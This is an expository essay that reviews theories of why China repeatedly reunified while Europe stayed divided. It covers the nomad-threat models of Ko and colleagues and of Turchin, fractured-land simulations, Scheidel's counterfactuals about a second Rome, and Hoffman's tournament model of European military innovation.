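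The model represents a continent as a line from 0 to 1, with people spread evenly along it. An outside threat of size Λ strikes at one end or both, and its damage at distance t from the frontier is Λ − αt. Each state chooses a capital and an army of size M, whose strength at distance t from the capital is M − βt². The army costs θM², so doubling its size quadruples its cost. Rulers must protect at least a share δ of the population or lose power in a revolution, and a state survives only if its taxes cover the cost of its army.

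Suppose that δ is 0.8, α is 1 and β is 3, and that a severe threat with Λ = 1 comes from the left. Rulers can leave the first fifth of the line undefended and place the capital where that stretch ends. The damage there has fallen to 0.8, so they need an army of 0.8, which costs 0.64θ. A single empire pays for it with the whole continent's taxes. If two equal states share the continent, the one on the frontier needs an army at least as large but collects only half the taxes.

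Suppose that moderate threats with Λ = 0.5 come from both ends. Two states can each give up the outermost tenth of the line and stop the enemy there with a local army of 0.4. An empire has to hold both places from a capital in the middle, 0.4 away from each. Its army loses 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 in strength over that distance, so it needs a size of 0.88 to arrive with 0.4.

| Threat | Total taxes needed under one empire | Total taxes needed under two equal states |
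|---|---|---|
| Severe, from one side | 0.64θ | At least 1.28θ |
| Moderate, from both sides | 0.77θ | At least 0.32θ |

The two-state figures are minimums because rivals may also arm against each other. In the model, a severe threat from one side bankrupts the frontier state long before it would bankrupt an empire, while threats from both sides strain the empire first. The second result holds only if armies weaken quickly over distance (a high β). If β were 0, an empire would need only 0.16θ against the two moderate threats, half as much as two states would. Ko and his co-authors think β was high before modern transport. They cite the eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo, who calculated that a soldier needed one porter for a march of 18 days and three for a march of 31.

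The model also predicts that an empire facing a threat from one side will put its capital near that frontier, even if most people live elsewhere. Beijing or Chang'an (now Xi'an) was the capital for 84 percent of the years of unified rule between 221 BCE and 1911, which number 1,418 by the paper's count. Under the Han, the region around Chang'an held about 4 percent of the population, compared with 60 percent in the central-eastern region. This fits the prediction well, though a dynasty might also have kept its capital where it first gathered its supporters.

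### Nomad attacks and unity, decade by decade

The statistical test of this link uses a dataset that James Kai-sing Kung and Ying Bai compiled on nomad attacks on the Central Plain from 220 BCE to 1839, and classifies China as unified or divided in each decade. The average decade had 2.5 attacks, and China was unified in 59 percent of the decades.

Each additional attack was associated with a 1.2-percentage-point lower probability of unity in the same decade and a 2-point higher probability in the next. The authors expected this pattern, because an invasion can first break up a state and later encourage a stronger one to form. Since unity tends to persist, the small gains add up to a long-run increase of 6.3 points per attack. A second method, which also allows unity to affect attacks, gives an increase of 8.3 points.

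Droughts often drove herders to attack, so the paper also uses droughts and floods to isolate changes in attacks that Chinese politics did not cause. This method gives an estimate of 20.4 points, but the paper cautions that bad weather could have affected Chinese unity in other ways, such as through failed harvests.

Taken literally, the 6.3-point estimate implies that without nomad attacks China would have been unified in about 43 percent of decades instead of 59, which would make the steppe one cause among several. The highest estimate, 20.4 points, implies a figure of about 7 percent, which would make the steppe nearly the whole explanation. The data cannot support such a large extrapolation with much confidence, but the lower estimate rests on fewer doubtful assumptions.

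The Chinese data also have a more basic limit. They can show whether more attacks went with more unity, but not whether it mattered that the attacks came from one direction, because all the major invasions of China before 1800 came from the north. The same test is not possible for Europe, where counts of states exist only for every hundredth year. The most original part of the theory therefore rests on the model and a few European cases.

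### Wider swings in population

Ko and colleagues also predict that population will rise and fall more sharply in China than in Europe. In peacetime, an empire can keep taxes low, which leaves families with more income to raise children. But it protects only as many people as it must. Competing states tax more heavily and build larger armies against each other, and those armies incidentally protect more of the continent when outsiders invade. Chinese taxes were indeed lower, at 11.8 grams of silver per person in 1750, compared with a European average of 58.

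Population estimates show the predicted swings. China lost roughly 30 million people between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol invasions, and perhaps up to a quarter of its population when the Yuan dynasty fell in the following century. Estimates also drop after the fall of the Han, the An Lushan rebellion and the end of the Ming. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one continent-wide collapse, the Black Death. The two regions' populations varied about equally until about 600, and the contrast appears only after that, when China had reunited and Europe remained divided.

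Early population figures are rough, and some apparent losses exist only because officials stopped counting people. Government records put China's population at 7 million after the Han collapse, while the historian Cao Shuji estimates 23 million. The paper uses Cao's more cautious series and still finds large drops. It extends the argument to economic output, but its evidence is for population, so the claim about output is an inference.

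Even if this finding were secure, it would be better evidence about the effects of unity than about its cause. Any theory in which China had one large state that occasionally collapsed would predict deep falls in population, whether that state arose because of nomads or farmland.

### Europe's nomads and China's south

Huns, Avars, Magyars and Mongols also reached Europe, but none of them drove its kingdoms to unite into one state. Defenders of the steppe theory reply that the pressure was much weaker in the west. Ko and colleagues cite a count of seven great waves of nomad invasion since the first century CE, of which six reached China and two reached Europe. Forests, mountains and distance protected western Europe. Vienna, its easternmost major city, is about as far from the steppe as Guangzhou, China's southernmost. Eastern Europe was more exposed and produced very large empires, most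 recently Russia.

The two versions of the theory explain Europe's division differently. In a blog post about Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Turchin argues that would-be European empires fell apart because they lacked an overwhelming external enemy. Ko and his co-authors argue that early ones fell apart because they had too many enemies. The Carolingians, for instance, faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim forces on different fronts.

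The Ottoman advance, a strong and lasting threat from the southeast, offers a way to test both. The economist Murat Iyigun found that it reduced warfare among eastern European states between 1410 and 1700. States there also consolidated, which supports the idea that a single strong enemy encourages larger states. But the period after 1100 is a problem for Ko and his co-authors, because most outside threats to western Europe faded and the number of states kept rising. They concede that their argument cannot explain the increase, and say that the early invasions created division, which city-states and the Church then helped to preserve.

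Southern China is harder to explain. Guangzhou was hardly more exposed to cavalry than Vienna, yet it belonged to the empire. Turchin's version offers a reasonable explanation, that nomads made the northern states militarily stronger and those states then conquered the south. The fourteen northern unifications fit this account.

The model of Ko and his co-authors accounts for the south less well. It takes the number of states as given and shows only whether they can fund themselves. When the northern state goes bankrupt, the model doesn't determine who replaces it, and a safe, solvent southern state would seem a likely candidate. In reality, the north nearly always conquered the south. Their theory therefore explains why a divided China was fragile, but it needs something like Turchin's militarised north to explain how China was unified.

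The most direct challenge to this explanation is the fractured-land simulation, which unified China without a steppe and changed little when it included one. Turchin's main reply is that only one of 49 simulated unifications in the model's 2020 version began near Xi'an, where more real ones began than anywhere else. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues can answer that their later version does produce empires from that area, but it does so only after they add the steppe and the loess soils. So the steppe seems to matter for where Chinese empires began, even if the simulation can unify China without it.

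The steppe test in the fractured-land model also covers only part of Turchin's theory. It leaves out the core of his mirror-empire argument, that farming states become better organised in response to the nomads. Bennett's model includes this feedback, but it makes Europe more unified than it was. Its cells are about 25,000 square kilometres, more than ten times the size of those in the fractured-land model, so it may blur the straits and mountain passes that kept European states apart. Until someone runs the feedback on the finer map, the two simulations cannot settle how much of China's unity came from its nomads and how much from its land.

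## Scheidel on why no second Rome arose

Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) combines terrain and the steppe with a third cause, the loss of the ability to tax. Scheidel is surprised that nobody rebuilt Rome, and he isn't much interested in why it fell. In an outline of the book, he points out that every empire in history broke up unless it turned into a nation-state, and that by the fifth century Rome's collapse was arguably overdue.

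By the estimates given earlier, Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europeans and no later power ruled more than about 20 percent, so even the most successful later state would have had to roughly quadruple its share to equal Rome. A reviewer for the Cato Institute puts Rome's share at about three-quarters.

Scheidel also looks at the area that Rome ruled at its height, which included North Africa and much of the Middle East. In his opening chapter, he estimates that the Persian Empire ruled at most 30 percent of that area's people in the fifth century BCE. The Ottomans ruled no larger a share two thousand years later.

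### How Rome managed it

Rome's main strength was the number of men it could send to war. The Republic gave citizenship generously to newcomers, so its citizen body grew quickly, and it demanded military service from citizens in place of most taxes. It also made alliances with the other communities of Italy that rewarded their elites, and Hannibal found it hard to turn these allies against Rome when he invaded. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Koyama's (2021) review of Scheidel's book, compares the Republic to a gang that compensates its victims with a share in the next robbery. The system needed constant war, and Rome fought in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE.

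Koyama calculated what share of the population various states kept under arms.

| State and year | Population | Army | Share under arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic, 225 BCE | 3 million | 160,000 | 5.3% |
| Roman Empire, 100 CE | 60 million | 360,000 | 0.6% |
| England, 1600 | 4 million | 18,000 | 0.45% |
| France, 1695 | 20 million | 400,000 | 2% |
| Qing China, 1700 | 150 million | 800,000 | 0.5% |
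| Sweden, 1707 | 1.4 million | 120,000 | 8.5% |
| Prussia, 1750 | 3.75 million | 150,000 | 4% |

Farming societies normally kept less than 1 percent of their people under arms, because soldiers ate food without producing any. The Roman Republic had 160,000 soldiers in 225 BCE, but at that rate it would have had fewer than 30,000. Its richest rivals, the Seleucid and Ptolemaic kingdoms, each relied on about 36,000 core troops and 15,000 mercenaries, and could not easily replace them. Rome could therefore lose many battles and still win the war. Sweden and Prussia later mobilised at rates similar to the Republic's, but Sweden's military power collapsed within decades, while Rome kept up its effort for centuries. The empire of 100 CE mobilised a far smaller share of its people, which suggests that Rome needed extreme mobilisation to conquer its territory but not to hold it.

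Rome's location helped too. From about 1500 BCE, the great powers of western Eurasia fought and bargained in and around the Middle East. This network was slow to reach the western Mediterranean, so no major power interfered while Rome was taking over Italy. Later, Scheidel told Stanford News in *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, the larger kingdoms to the east were busy fighting each other. No later European state had this advantage, because Rome's conquests had extended the network across the west.

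The third condition was control of the sea. Rome won naval dominance in the western Mediterranean in its first war with Carthage (264–241 BCE) and eventually held the entire Mediterranean coastline, which no state has done since. Rome struggled badly against Carthage alone, and Scheidel suspects that a few more naval powers might have stopped it.

Koyama adds a fourth condition, the climate. Rome expanded during a warm, wet and unusually stable period that raised harvests around the Mediterranean. Farmers in northern Europe had not yet cleared the forests or adopted the iron plough, so the south had a larger population advantage than it would ever have again.

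Scheidel also asks when Rome's rise could have been stopped. He thinks the best chance was in the late fourth century BCE, if Alexander had turned west and upset the balance of power in Italy. He considers Hannibal's invasion a century later an "unpromising" one. Koyama agrees, noting that Hannibal failed three times to take Nola, a much smaller city than Rome. Scheidel concludes that Rome's rise depended on rare starting conditions but became very hard to prevent once they were in place.

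### A Roman Empire in the simulation

The fractured-land simulation does not normally produce anything like the Roman Empire, so Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried to create one. They first raised the productivity of Mediterranean farmland, which made states there slightly larger. Then they restored the original productivity and gave Rome a military advantage, on the theory that its culture was unusually warlike. Neither change produced an empire.

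Larger Mediterranean empires appeared only when the authors made both changes together, and even these empires did not regularly expand beyond the Alps. The authors conclude that Rome depended on a rare combination of circumstances, including early control of the sea. This fits Scheidel's argument that no single Roman advantage would have been enough.

The test is probably too hard on Rome, though, because the model makes wars across the sea rarer and overseas reinforcement weaker even when one power controls the whole sea. But a state that had defeated every rival navy could move troops and grain more easily by ship than by road. Turchin makes this point when he argues that inland seas often connect places, and Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors themselves list the Mediterranean's role as a route among the causes of Rome's rise. The simulation therefore includes the way a sea can divide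 a region when several navies share it, but omits the way it can help unite the region once one navy controls it.

### Scheidel's counterfactual method

To find out why no later state repeated Rome's success, Scheidel relies on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Anyone who says that one event caused another implies that the second would not have happened without the first, so he thinks historians should make such claims openly. In a short essay on the book, he complains that they are "sadly resistant" to doing so.

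Scheidel follows two rules for his counterfactuals. The first is the minimal rewrite, changing as little of actual history as possible. For example, an army may win a battle it narrowly lost, but it may not have ten times as many soldiers. The second is to avoid arguments that depend on a chain of further consequences, since each added step makes the result harder to control. Europe's division owed a lot to luck if a small change would have produced an empire on Rome's scale, and was robust if only large changes would have done so.

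Scheidel applies the method to seven periods between the sixth and early nineteenth centuries, with the Second World War as a postscript. He finds no plausible small change that would have produced a lasting empire in any of them.

### The bids from Justinian to Napoleon

The eastern Roman emperor Justinian I made the first attempt to rebuild the empire in the mid-sixth century, when his armies retook North Africa and Italy. Koyama thinks this was perhaps the best chance anyone had. New invasions and bubonic plague soon undid his gains. Removing the plague would be a modest change to history, but the larger problem would remain, because the eastern empire never had the manpower that had allowed the Republic to conquer western Europe and keep it.

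Arab armies conquered most of Spain early in the eighth century and pushed into France, where the Franks defeated them at Tours in 732. Scheidel accepts that an Arab victory could have led to a lasting Arab presence in northern Europe and some conversion to Islam. He does not believe it could have led to one Arab empire across much of the continent, because the conquerors were divided and the caliphs in Damascus had little control over their western provinces. Even with a victory at Tours, such an empire would have required a far more cohesive caliphate.

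Charlemagne's empire came next, around 800, but raised the largest state's share of the population only modestly. Frankish kings customarily divided their realm among their sons, which Scheidel regards as a built-in limit on how long a large Frankish state could last. To keep the realm whole, they would have had to abandon the custom or have only one surviving heir in each generation.

The German emperors of the tenth to thirteenth centuries had even less success, and the Ottonian dynasty barely raised the share. By then landed nobles had taken over much of the power and revenue that kings once held, and the papacy also obstructed the emperors. Koyama writes that, besides winning wars, anyone trying to rebuild a centralised empire in medieval Europe would have needed to create a tax system from scratch, destroy the local nobilities, crush the independent cities and bring the Church under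 control. A small rewrite of history could not have brought about all of these changes.

The Mongols invaded eastern and central Europe in the mid-thirteenth century and could defeat European armies in the field. But Mongol warfare required about ten horses per man, more than central and western Europe could support. Koyama argues that even a complete Mongol victory would probably have left the states beyond the Mongols' reach more divided than before.

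The Mongols had conquered southern China by 1279, however, despite its distance from the steppe. They had taken northern China first, and its farms and soldiers probably made the southern conquest possible. Western Europe had no comparable base next to the steppe, so the Mongols could have built an empire there only if the geography had been different.

According to Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors, the sixteenth-century Habsburg emperor Charles V came closer to ruling Europe than anyone else since Rome. His kingdoms came to him through generations of well-chosen marriages and lucky inheritances, and he governed them separately. He faced the Ottomans in the Mediterranean, France in Italy and Protestant princes in Germany, and could never concentrate on one of them. To build a lasting empire, he would have had to merge his kingdoms and get rid of at least some of his enemies. When he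 abdicated, he divided his lands between his son, Philip II of Spain, and his brother Ferdinand. Scheidel also considers whether Philip could have succeeded by conquering England in 1588, and argues that Spanish rule there might have stiffened resistance among the Dutch and the German Protestants.

The Ottomans united much of the Mediterranean, from the Maghreb through Egypt to the Balkans, but they never controlled its whole coast as Rome had. They and the Habsburgs, the two great powers of the century, helped keep each other in check. To repeat Rome's success, the Ottomans would probably have had to drive the Habsburgs out of Spain and Italy, which would have been much harder than winning one more siege or naval battle.

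Louis XIV and Napoleon both lost to coalitions in which Britain played a leading part. In 1695 Louis had about 2 percent of France's people under arms, but England had the same share, and France's other enemies had armies too. Scheidel says mass mobilisation on the Roman model returned to Europe only with the French Revolution, so Napoleon had one of the Roman Republic's advantages. Unlike the Republic, though, he was surrounded by well-organised states, and after Trafalgar in 1805 Britain dominated the sea. Scheidel argues that a less ambitious Napoleon would have left Britain's position largely intact and fallen short of Rome's scale, while the real Napoleon was bound to overreach.

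Koyama concludes that a second Rome was unlikely from the start and became less likely over time. Medieval rulers lacked the taxes and soldiers to build a large empire. Early modern rulers had more of both, but so did their rivals, who also knew how to ally against the strongest power.

### How Scheidel ranks the causes

Scheidel distinguishes ultimate causes, the environmental conditions that shaped what states could do, from proximate ones, which were political and cultural. The ultimate causes are Europe's long coastlines, mountain barriers, lack of large river basins that could support a central power and, perhaps most important in his view, distance from the steppe. He says these features "nudged" European states towards division without determining the outcome.

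Among the proximate causes, he gives the most weight to the decay of taxation. The Roman Empire paid its soldiers from taxes, so they depended on the ruler for their living. In the kingdoms that replaced the western empire, Germanic warriors gained control of land and lived off it, so they no longer needed royal pay. As taxation declined, kings could not afford to hire other soldiers. Armies shrank and power passed to local lords. In China, by contrast, new dynasties could restore the land tax after a collapse and use it to pay for reunification.

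The last factor is religion. In a passage from the book's final pages, reprinted in *Excerpts from Escape from Rome*, Scheidel describes the Church's role as more ambiguous because it both contributed to Europe's division and helped to offset it. Elsewhere in the book, in a line quoted by The Christian Century, he calls the case for Christianity as a critical cause of failed empire-building "extremely weak". He thinks Europe would probably have split up even further and faster without the Church and the Latin it kept in use.

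### Can the causes be separated?

The ranking is hard to test because the causes depend on each other. In his final pages, Scheidel argues that without the Carpathians the steppe would reach Vienna, and without the Alps it might reach even farther west, bringing mounted warriors who could have pushed Europeans to form large empires. On this view, mountains kept Europe divided partly by keeping the steppe away, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the division to credit to mountains and how much to distance from the steppe.

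The steppe also affected taxation. In Koyama's summary of the argument, war with the nomads kept central military authority in China from disintegrating completely during dynastic crises. If so, the steppe frontier partly explains both why China could restore its land tax and why taxes decayed in Europe, which had no such frontier.

Bids for a second Rome failed both with and without regular taxation. Justinian's state still collected taxes, the Carolingians and German emperors had little regular taxation, and Louis XIV could tax well enough to maintain 400,000 soldiers. Lost taxation can therefore explain the medieval failures but not the whole series. The loss may have mattered most because it lasted long enough for several states of similar strength to develop. Scheidel thinks the environment and the growth of states reinforced each other in this way, creating ever stronger path dependence,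 in which early outcomes make similar ones more likely later. Without the decay of taxes, he writes, a repeat of Rome "might no longer have been impossible".

The fractured-land simulation gives a different answer, because its states have no tax systems, nobles or churches. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues restarted it from the map of 250 CE, when Rome still dominated Europe and China had split into three kingdoms, and included the random crises described earlier. Europe became less unified, and China soon became more unified than Europe. In runs where the Roman Empire collapsed, it never came back, while every collapse in China led to a new phase of unification. Another set of runs began with Europe dominated by an empire the size of Charlemagne's and China split into seven pieces, and China still always ended up more unified.

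These results support Scheidel's claim that the failure to restore Rome was no accident, but they suggest that geography was enough to cause it. If the model is right, a Europe that kept its tax system would still have been unlikely to reunite. The model cannot settle the matter because it cannot represent a tax system that survives a collapse. Bennett, in *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, recommends simulation for this kind of problem and cites Scheidel's question as a recent example. Simulations do not yet agree, though, since Bennett's own makes Europe more unified than it was.

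In Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021), Paolo Tedesco objects that the world's regions influenced one another, which makes it harder to tell which factor was crucial. He is writing about the origins of modernity, but the same difficulty applies to the steppe, since dealings with other empires along the way had often shaped the nomads who reached Europe.

### Does the account explain too much?

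The Oxford historian Peter Thonemann makes the sharpest criticism of Scheidel's method in *But What If…* (2020), a review for the *Times Literary Supplement*. He argues that Scheidel's two rules, which allow only one small change and limit how far its consequences may be followed, almost always lead to the conclusion that history would have turned out much the same. An Arab victory at Tours, for example, might have led to an independent Arab-Berber empire ruled from Paris or Aachen, but the rules exclude this possibility because it takes more than one step to reach.

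Thonemann also accuses Scheidel of breaking his own rule when it suits him. Scheidel rules out one possible path to empire by arguing that a Spanish conquest of England would have provoked resistance elsewhere, but that resistance is itself a second-order effect. Thonemann argues that nobody can know what would have followed from any of his alternatives. He does not claim that any of them would probably have reunited Europe.

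Koyama replies that Scheidel wants to know how robust Europe's division was and doesn't need to trace every alternative history. Unlikely things do happen, but Scheidel only has to show that a centralised empire was improbable and became more so, and Koyama thinks he succeeds. Koyama isn't a neutral judge, since he co-wrote the fractured-land paper and the model of one-sided and two-sided threats, and Scheidel draws on that model. Even so, Koyama admits that historical counterfactuals remain "more of an art than a science". Turchin accepts them only when they rest on explicit mathematical models.

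Scheidel's case is strongest over the short term, since it is hard to see how one changed battle could have given Charlemagne's heirs a tax system or the Mongols enough pasture. His longer claim, that Europe would have stayed divided for thirteen centuries under almost any small change, needs more support than the rules can give it. Each bid for empire failed for its own reasons, including plague, inheritance, horses and hostile alliances. We would expect such a list if geography kept creating obstacles, but also if Europe's would-be emperors were unlucky several times in a row.

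Suppose each of the seven periods had an independent 10 percent chance of producing a lasting empire. The probability that at least one would have succeeded is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. With a 2 percent chance each time, it falls to about 13 percent. Either chance would count as "unlikely" for any single bid, so Scheidel's verbal method cannot distinguish between them, even though Europe's long division is close to a coin toss under the first and fairly predictable under the second. The count of seven is also a matter of judgement. Koyama notes, for instance, that it leaves out the eastern emperor Leo I's attempt to recover the west in 468.

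The answer also depends on the standard of success. Scheidel asks whether anyone could have built something comparable to Rome, which ruled 80 percent of Europeans. A state that ruled 40 percent might have ended the balance of power, and creating it would have required a smaller change to history. If Charles V's heirs had kept his lands together, or Napoleon had stopped before invading Russia, the resulting state could have dominated its neighbours for generations, even if it did not resemble Rome.

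Scheidel has not applied the same test to China as carefully. For a fair comparison, he would need to ask whether small changes, such as the Sui failing to conquer the south in 589, could have left China permanently divided. If so, chance played a larger part in the contrast between China and Europe than his account of Europe suggests. Koyama says that no one has yet written a full counterfactual study of a China that stayed fragmented.

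## Hoffman's tournament model of constant war

Louis XIV and Napoleon both lost to enemies who could raise money and soldiers on nearly the same scale. Philip Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) uses a model of such rivals to explain European conquest overseas. By 1800 Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land, and by 1914 they controlled 84 percent, counting Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States. Hoffman attributes this to gunpowder weapons, which originated in China but which Europeans improved more than anyone else. He argues that they did so because their rulers were competing in a "winner take all tournament", in which rulers with similar costs repeatedly fight for a prize that only the winner gets.

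The model is relevant to the contrast between Europe and China because it gives an exact condition under which two powers keep competing. If that condition isn't met, one of them gives up.

### When two rulers fight

Two rulers consider a war over a prize worth P. The prize can be territory, trade, glory or the defence of the faith, and the loser gets nothing. A ruler who takes part first pays a fixed cost b to set up an army, a navy and a system for funding them. He then decides how many units of resources, z, to spend trying to win. Each unit has a political cost c, which covers the concessions he makes and the resistance he risks when he raises taxes or recruits men. Ruler 1's political cost, c₁, is lower than ruler 2's, c₂.

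A ruler's chance of winning is his share of everything the two of them spend. The fractured-land simulation uses the same contest function for flat land, but there a polity's strength depends on the land it holds, while Hoffman's rulers choose how hard to fight. Ruler 1's expected gain is

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

He keeps spending until one more unit would cost him as much as it adds to his expected winnings, which happens when P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁. Ruler 2 does the same, so P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two conditions gives the total they spend:

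z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Ruler 2 then wins with probability c₁/(c₁ + c₂), and his expected gain after all costs works out as P × [c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b. He will fight only if this is at least zero. Rearranged, the condition for war is

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If the prize is smaller than that, ruler 2 stays out. Ruler 1 pays the fixed cost and takes the prize unopposed.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10.

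| Political costs (c₁, c₂) | Prize needed for war | Outcome | Total spent on fighting | Chance that ruler 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40 | War | 50 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | War | 33 | 33% |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | Ruler 2 stays out | 0 | None |
| 4 and 4 | 40 | War | 12.5 | 50% |

If both rulers have a cost of 1, the threshold is 40, so they fight and spend 25 units each. If ruler 2's cost is 3, the threshold rises to 160 and he doesn't contest the prize. The rivalry ends once the ratio of their costs passes about 2.2. As ruler 2's cost rises from 1 to that limit, total spending falls gradually from 50 to about 32, then drops abruptly to zero.

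Whether the rulers fight depends on the ratio of their costs, while the amount they spend depends on the sum. Two rulers who both find it hard to raise money will fight as readily as two who find it easy, but they will spend less.

In this model, both rulers would do better to bargain than to fight. With equal costs, each expects to win 50 but spends 35 to compete, for a net gain of 15, while splitting the prize peacefully would give each of them 50. The model therefore needs a reason why rulers don't bargain. In the Caltech interview *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman explains that rivals can divide money or land but not glory on the battlefield or victory over an enemy of the faith.

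European rulers also risked little by fighting. Hoffman told the History News Network that kings had learned from childhood to seek glory in war and did not risk their thrones even if they lost. He estimates that Versailles cost Louis XIV less than 2 percent of his tax revenue.

Turchin likes the book that grew out of the article but doubts that a taste for glory set Europeans apart. He asks whether Alexander, Caesar, Chinggis Khan or Toyotomi Hideyoshi glorified war any less than Louis XIV did. He also thinks the premise is unnecessary, because intense war eliminates societies that don't value fighting. If he is right, the taste for glory was partly a product of the tournament and cannot have started it.

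### Learning by fighting

In Hoffman's model, spending on war improves weapons. Each unit a ruler spends gives him one random draw of a possible innovation, such as a gun that loads faster, a stronger hull or a better way to supply troops. The more he spends, the better his best draw is likely to be. As a rough illustration, suppose each unit had a 2 percent chance of producing a useful improvement. The two low-cost rulers in the first row of the table, who spend 50 units between them, would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. The two high-cost rulers in the last row would have a 22 percent chance, although they are at war just as often.

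How far this learning can go depends on the technology. Cavalry and archery were thousands of years old, and armies had already worked out most of what could be done with them. Gunpowder was new, so much more was left to discover. Hoffman counts fortifications, drill, supply and administration as technology, as well as guns.

Copying keeps the rivalry close enough to continue. If the losing ruler copies the best innovation of each round, the two begin the next round level, with better weapons than before. If one ruler kept his innovations to himself, every unit he spent would count for more than his rival's, which is equivalent to having lower costs. Suppose his improvements made his spending a further 10 percent more effective each round while the other ruler learned nothing. After nine rounds his advantage would be about 2.4 to 1, and the other ruler would stop fighting.

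Hoffman told Caltech that for this to happen the countries have to be small and close to one another, so that a ruler who sees an enemy's better warship can build one like it. According to the first chapter of his book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), from the sixteenth century on Europeans also exported firearms and artillery to the rest of the world, and rulers across Asia and the Middle East hired European gun makers and tacticians. Seventeenth-century Chinese emperors used Jesuit missionaries to make better cannon.

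The strongest evidence for the learning mechanism is how fast weapons improved. Scheidel, reviewing the book in *The Montréal Review* in 2017, describes its data on rates of fire and the price of arms, which show productivity in weapons growing much faster than the European economy as a whole. Hoffman contrasts this with farming in early modern Europe, where markets were also highly competitive but productivity barely grew. Competition by itself therefore cannot explain the improvement in weapons.

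The lead this gave Europe is easy to exaggerate. Volley fire, in which rows of infantry take turns shooting and reloading to keep up nearly continuous gunfire, appeared in Europe in the 1590s. Japanese armies may have used it in the 1570s, and the Chinese had it in the late fourteenth century. Hoffman also mentions research by the historian Tonio Andrade suggesting that by 1700 European warships were probably better than Chinese ones, but European infantry drill was not. Turchin thinks Europeans pulled ahead of China in weaponry only by 1700 or perhaps 1800. This is compatible with the model, in which small gains accumulate over many wars, but it means the tournament went on for centuries before it made a decisive difference on land.

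### Four conditions and the war record

Hoffman's book reduces the argument to four conditions, which a review in *Insight Turkey* lists with page references. Rulers must fight frequent wars against opponents of similar size, spend huge sums on them, rely heavily on gunpowder weapons, and face few obstacles to adopting innovations. Each condition is necessary, and the four together are sufficient. Hoffman claims that western Europe met all of them without interruption from 1400 on and that no other part of Eurasia did.

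| Region | What was missing, in Hoffman's account |
|---|---|
| China | Rivals of similar size for long periods, high taxes, and enemies against whom guns worked well |
| Japan | War, once one family had won control of the country |
| India in the eighteenth century | Heavy spending, because local elites blocked tax collection |
| Ottoman Empire | High taxes, and a full shift away from cavalry and war galleys |
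| Russia | Full concentration on guns, because of wars against nomads |

China fought often, but mostly against enemies who gave it little reason to develop guns. Between 1500 and 1799 it was at war 56 percent of the time, slightly more than France at 52 percent and well below Spain at 81 percent. Without the wars against nomads, China's figure falls to 3 percent, or about nine years. Guns were not much use against nomads, so Chinese rulers had good reason to spend on cavalry.

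The 3 percent figure must leave out civil wars. The revolt of the Three Feudatories against the Qing, from 1673 to 1681, would fill most of those nine years by itself, and the wars that brought down the Ming lasted longer. These internal wars involved guns. Turchin notes that Chinese firearms developed quickly during the transitions from Yuan to Ming and from Ming to Qing, then stagnated once a new dynasty was secure. The figure is therefore a fair measure of how rarely a united China fought settled neighbours, but it understates how much gunpowder warfare the Chinese experienced. Turchin's observation supports Hoffman's model, because China innovated during tournaments, which lasted only until one side won.

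The case of India distinguishes Hoffman's theory from the simpler claim that constant war made Europe inventive, which he associates with Jared Diamond and the historian Paul Kennedy. After the Mughal Empire declined, Indian states of similar size fought each other continually. They adopted the latest weapons quickly, but most of the innovations came from Europe. Hoffman argues that this was because Indian rulers found it politically difficult to raise money. They resemble the two rulers in the last row of the earlier table, who have costs of 4 each and fight as often as the low-cost pair but spend a quarter as much.

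Hoffman infers from low taxes that a ruler could not collect more. The *Insight Turkey* reviewer calls this inference "somewhat functionalist", since some states may not have wanted more. The formula can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because either could produce frequent, cheap wars. If the prize were worth 25 instead of 100, two rulers with costs of 1 would also spend only 12.5, and they would still go to war if the fixed cost were low enough. For China, the model of Ko and colleagues also suggests that low taxes need not have meant weakness.

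In his 2016 review for EH.Net, the economic historian Jari Eloranta finds the comparison persuasive on the whole, although the figures for China and some other states are sporadic. He would have given more weight to how rulers paid for their wars. The Dutch and the British borrowed from domestic merchants at low interest rates, which he considers a huge advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. Hoffman's model could include cheap credit as a lower political cost, but it would not explain why only some states had it.

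### How Japan's tournament ended

Sixteenth-century Japan looked much like Europe on a smaller scale. Regional lords had been fighting one another for generations. They took up firearms soon after the Portuguese brought them in 1543 and used them well. But by 1590 Toyotomi Hideyoshi had brought the lords under his control. After his death Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his rivals at Sekigahara in 1600, and his family eliminated the last serious opposition at Osaka in 1615. Japan then had no major war for about two and a half centuries, so its rulers had little reason to improve their guns.

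The model describes this outcome well. No single lord could raise resources nearly as easily as the Tokugawa, so challenging them was not worth the fixed cost. To preserve their advantage after winning the tournament, the Tokugawa raised the other lords' costs. They limited most lords to one castle and made them spend alternate years in the capital, which used up money the lords might have spent on soldiers.

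In Hoffman's basic model, each round begins with the same costs as the last, whoever won. But in Japan and in the fractured-land simulation, the winner of one war entered the next with more land and more men. Suppose we change the earlier example so that the two rulers start with equal costs and each victory raises the loser's costs by a quarter relative to the winner's. Four straight wins would then raise the cost ratio from 1 to about 2.4, past the limit of 2.2. The chance that one ruler wins the first four rounds is about 22 percent. If neither does, whoever is ahead is still favoured to win each later round, so one of them will almost certainly pass the limit eventually.

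A lasting tournament therefore needs prizes that don't add much to the winner's strength, such as glory, a trading post or a border province. It also needs something to restore the loser. European wars had some of both, but they still eliminated weaker states. By the count in Turchin's post, the number of independent polities in Europe fell from more than 500 to around 30 between 1450 and 1914. Hoffman's equations do not explain why Europe stopped there while Japan went down to one.

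### Rivals taken as given

The tournament model assumes two rulers from the start, so it can explain the effects of division but not its origin. The rivalry persists because the model also assumes that the rulers' costs stay similar. To explain why Europe had several strong states in 1500 and China only one, historians have to look for causes outside the model.

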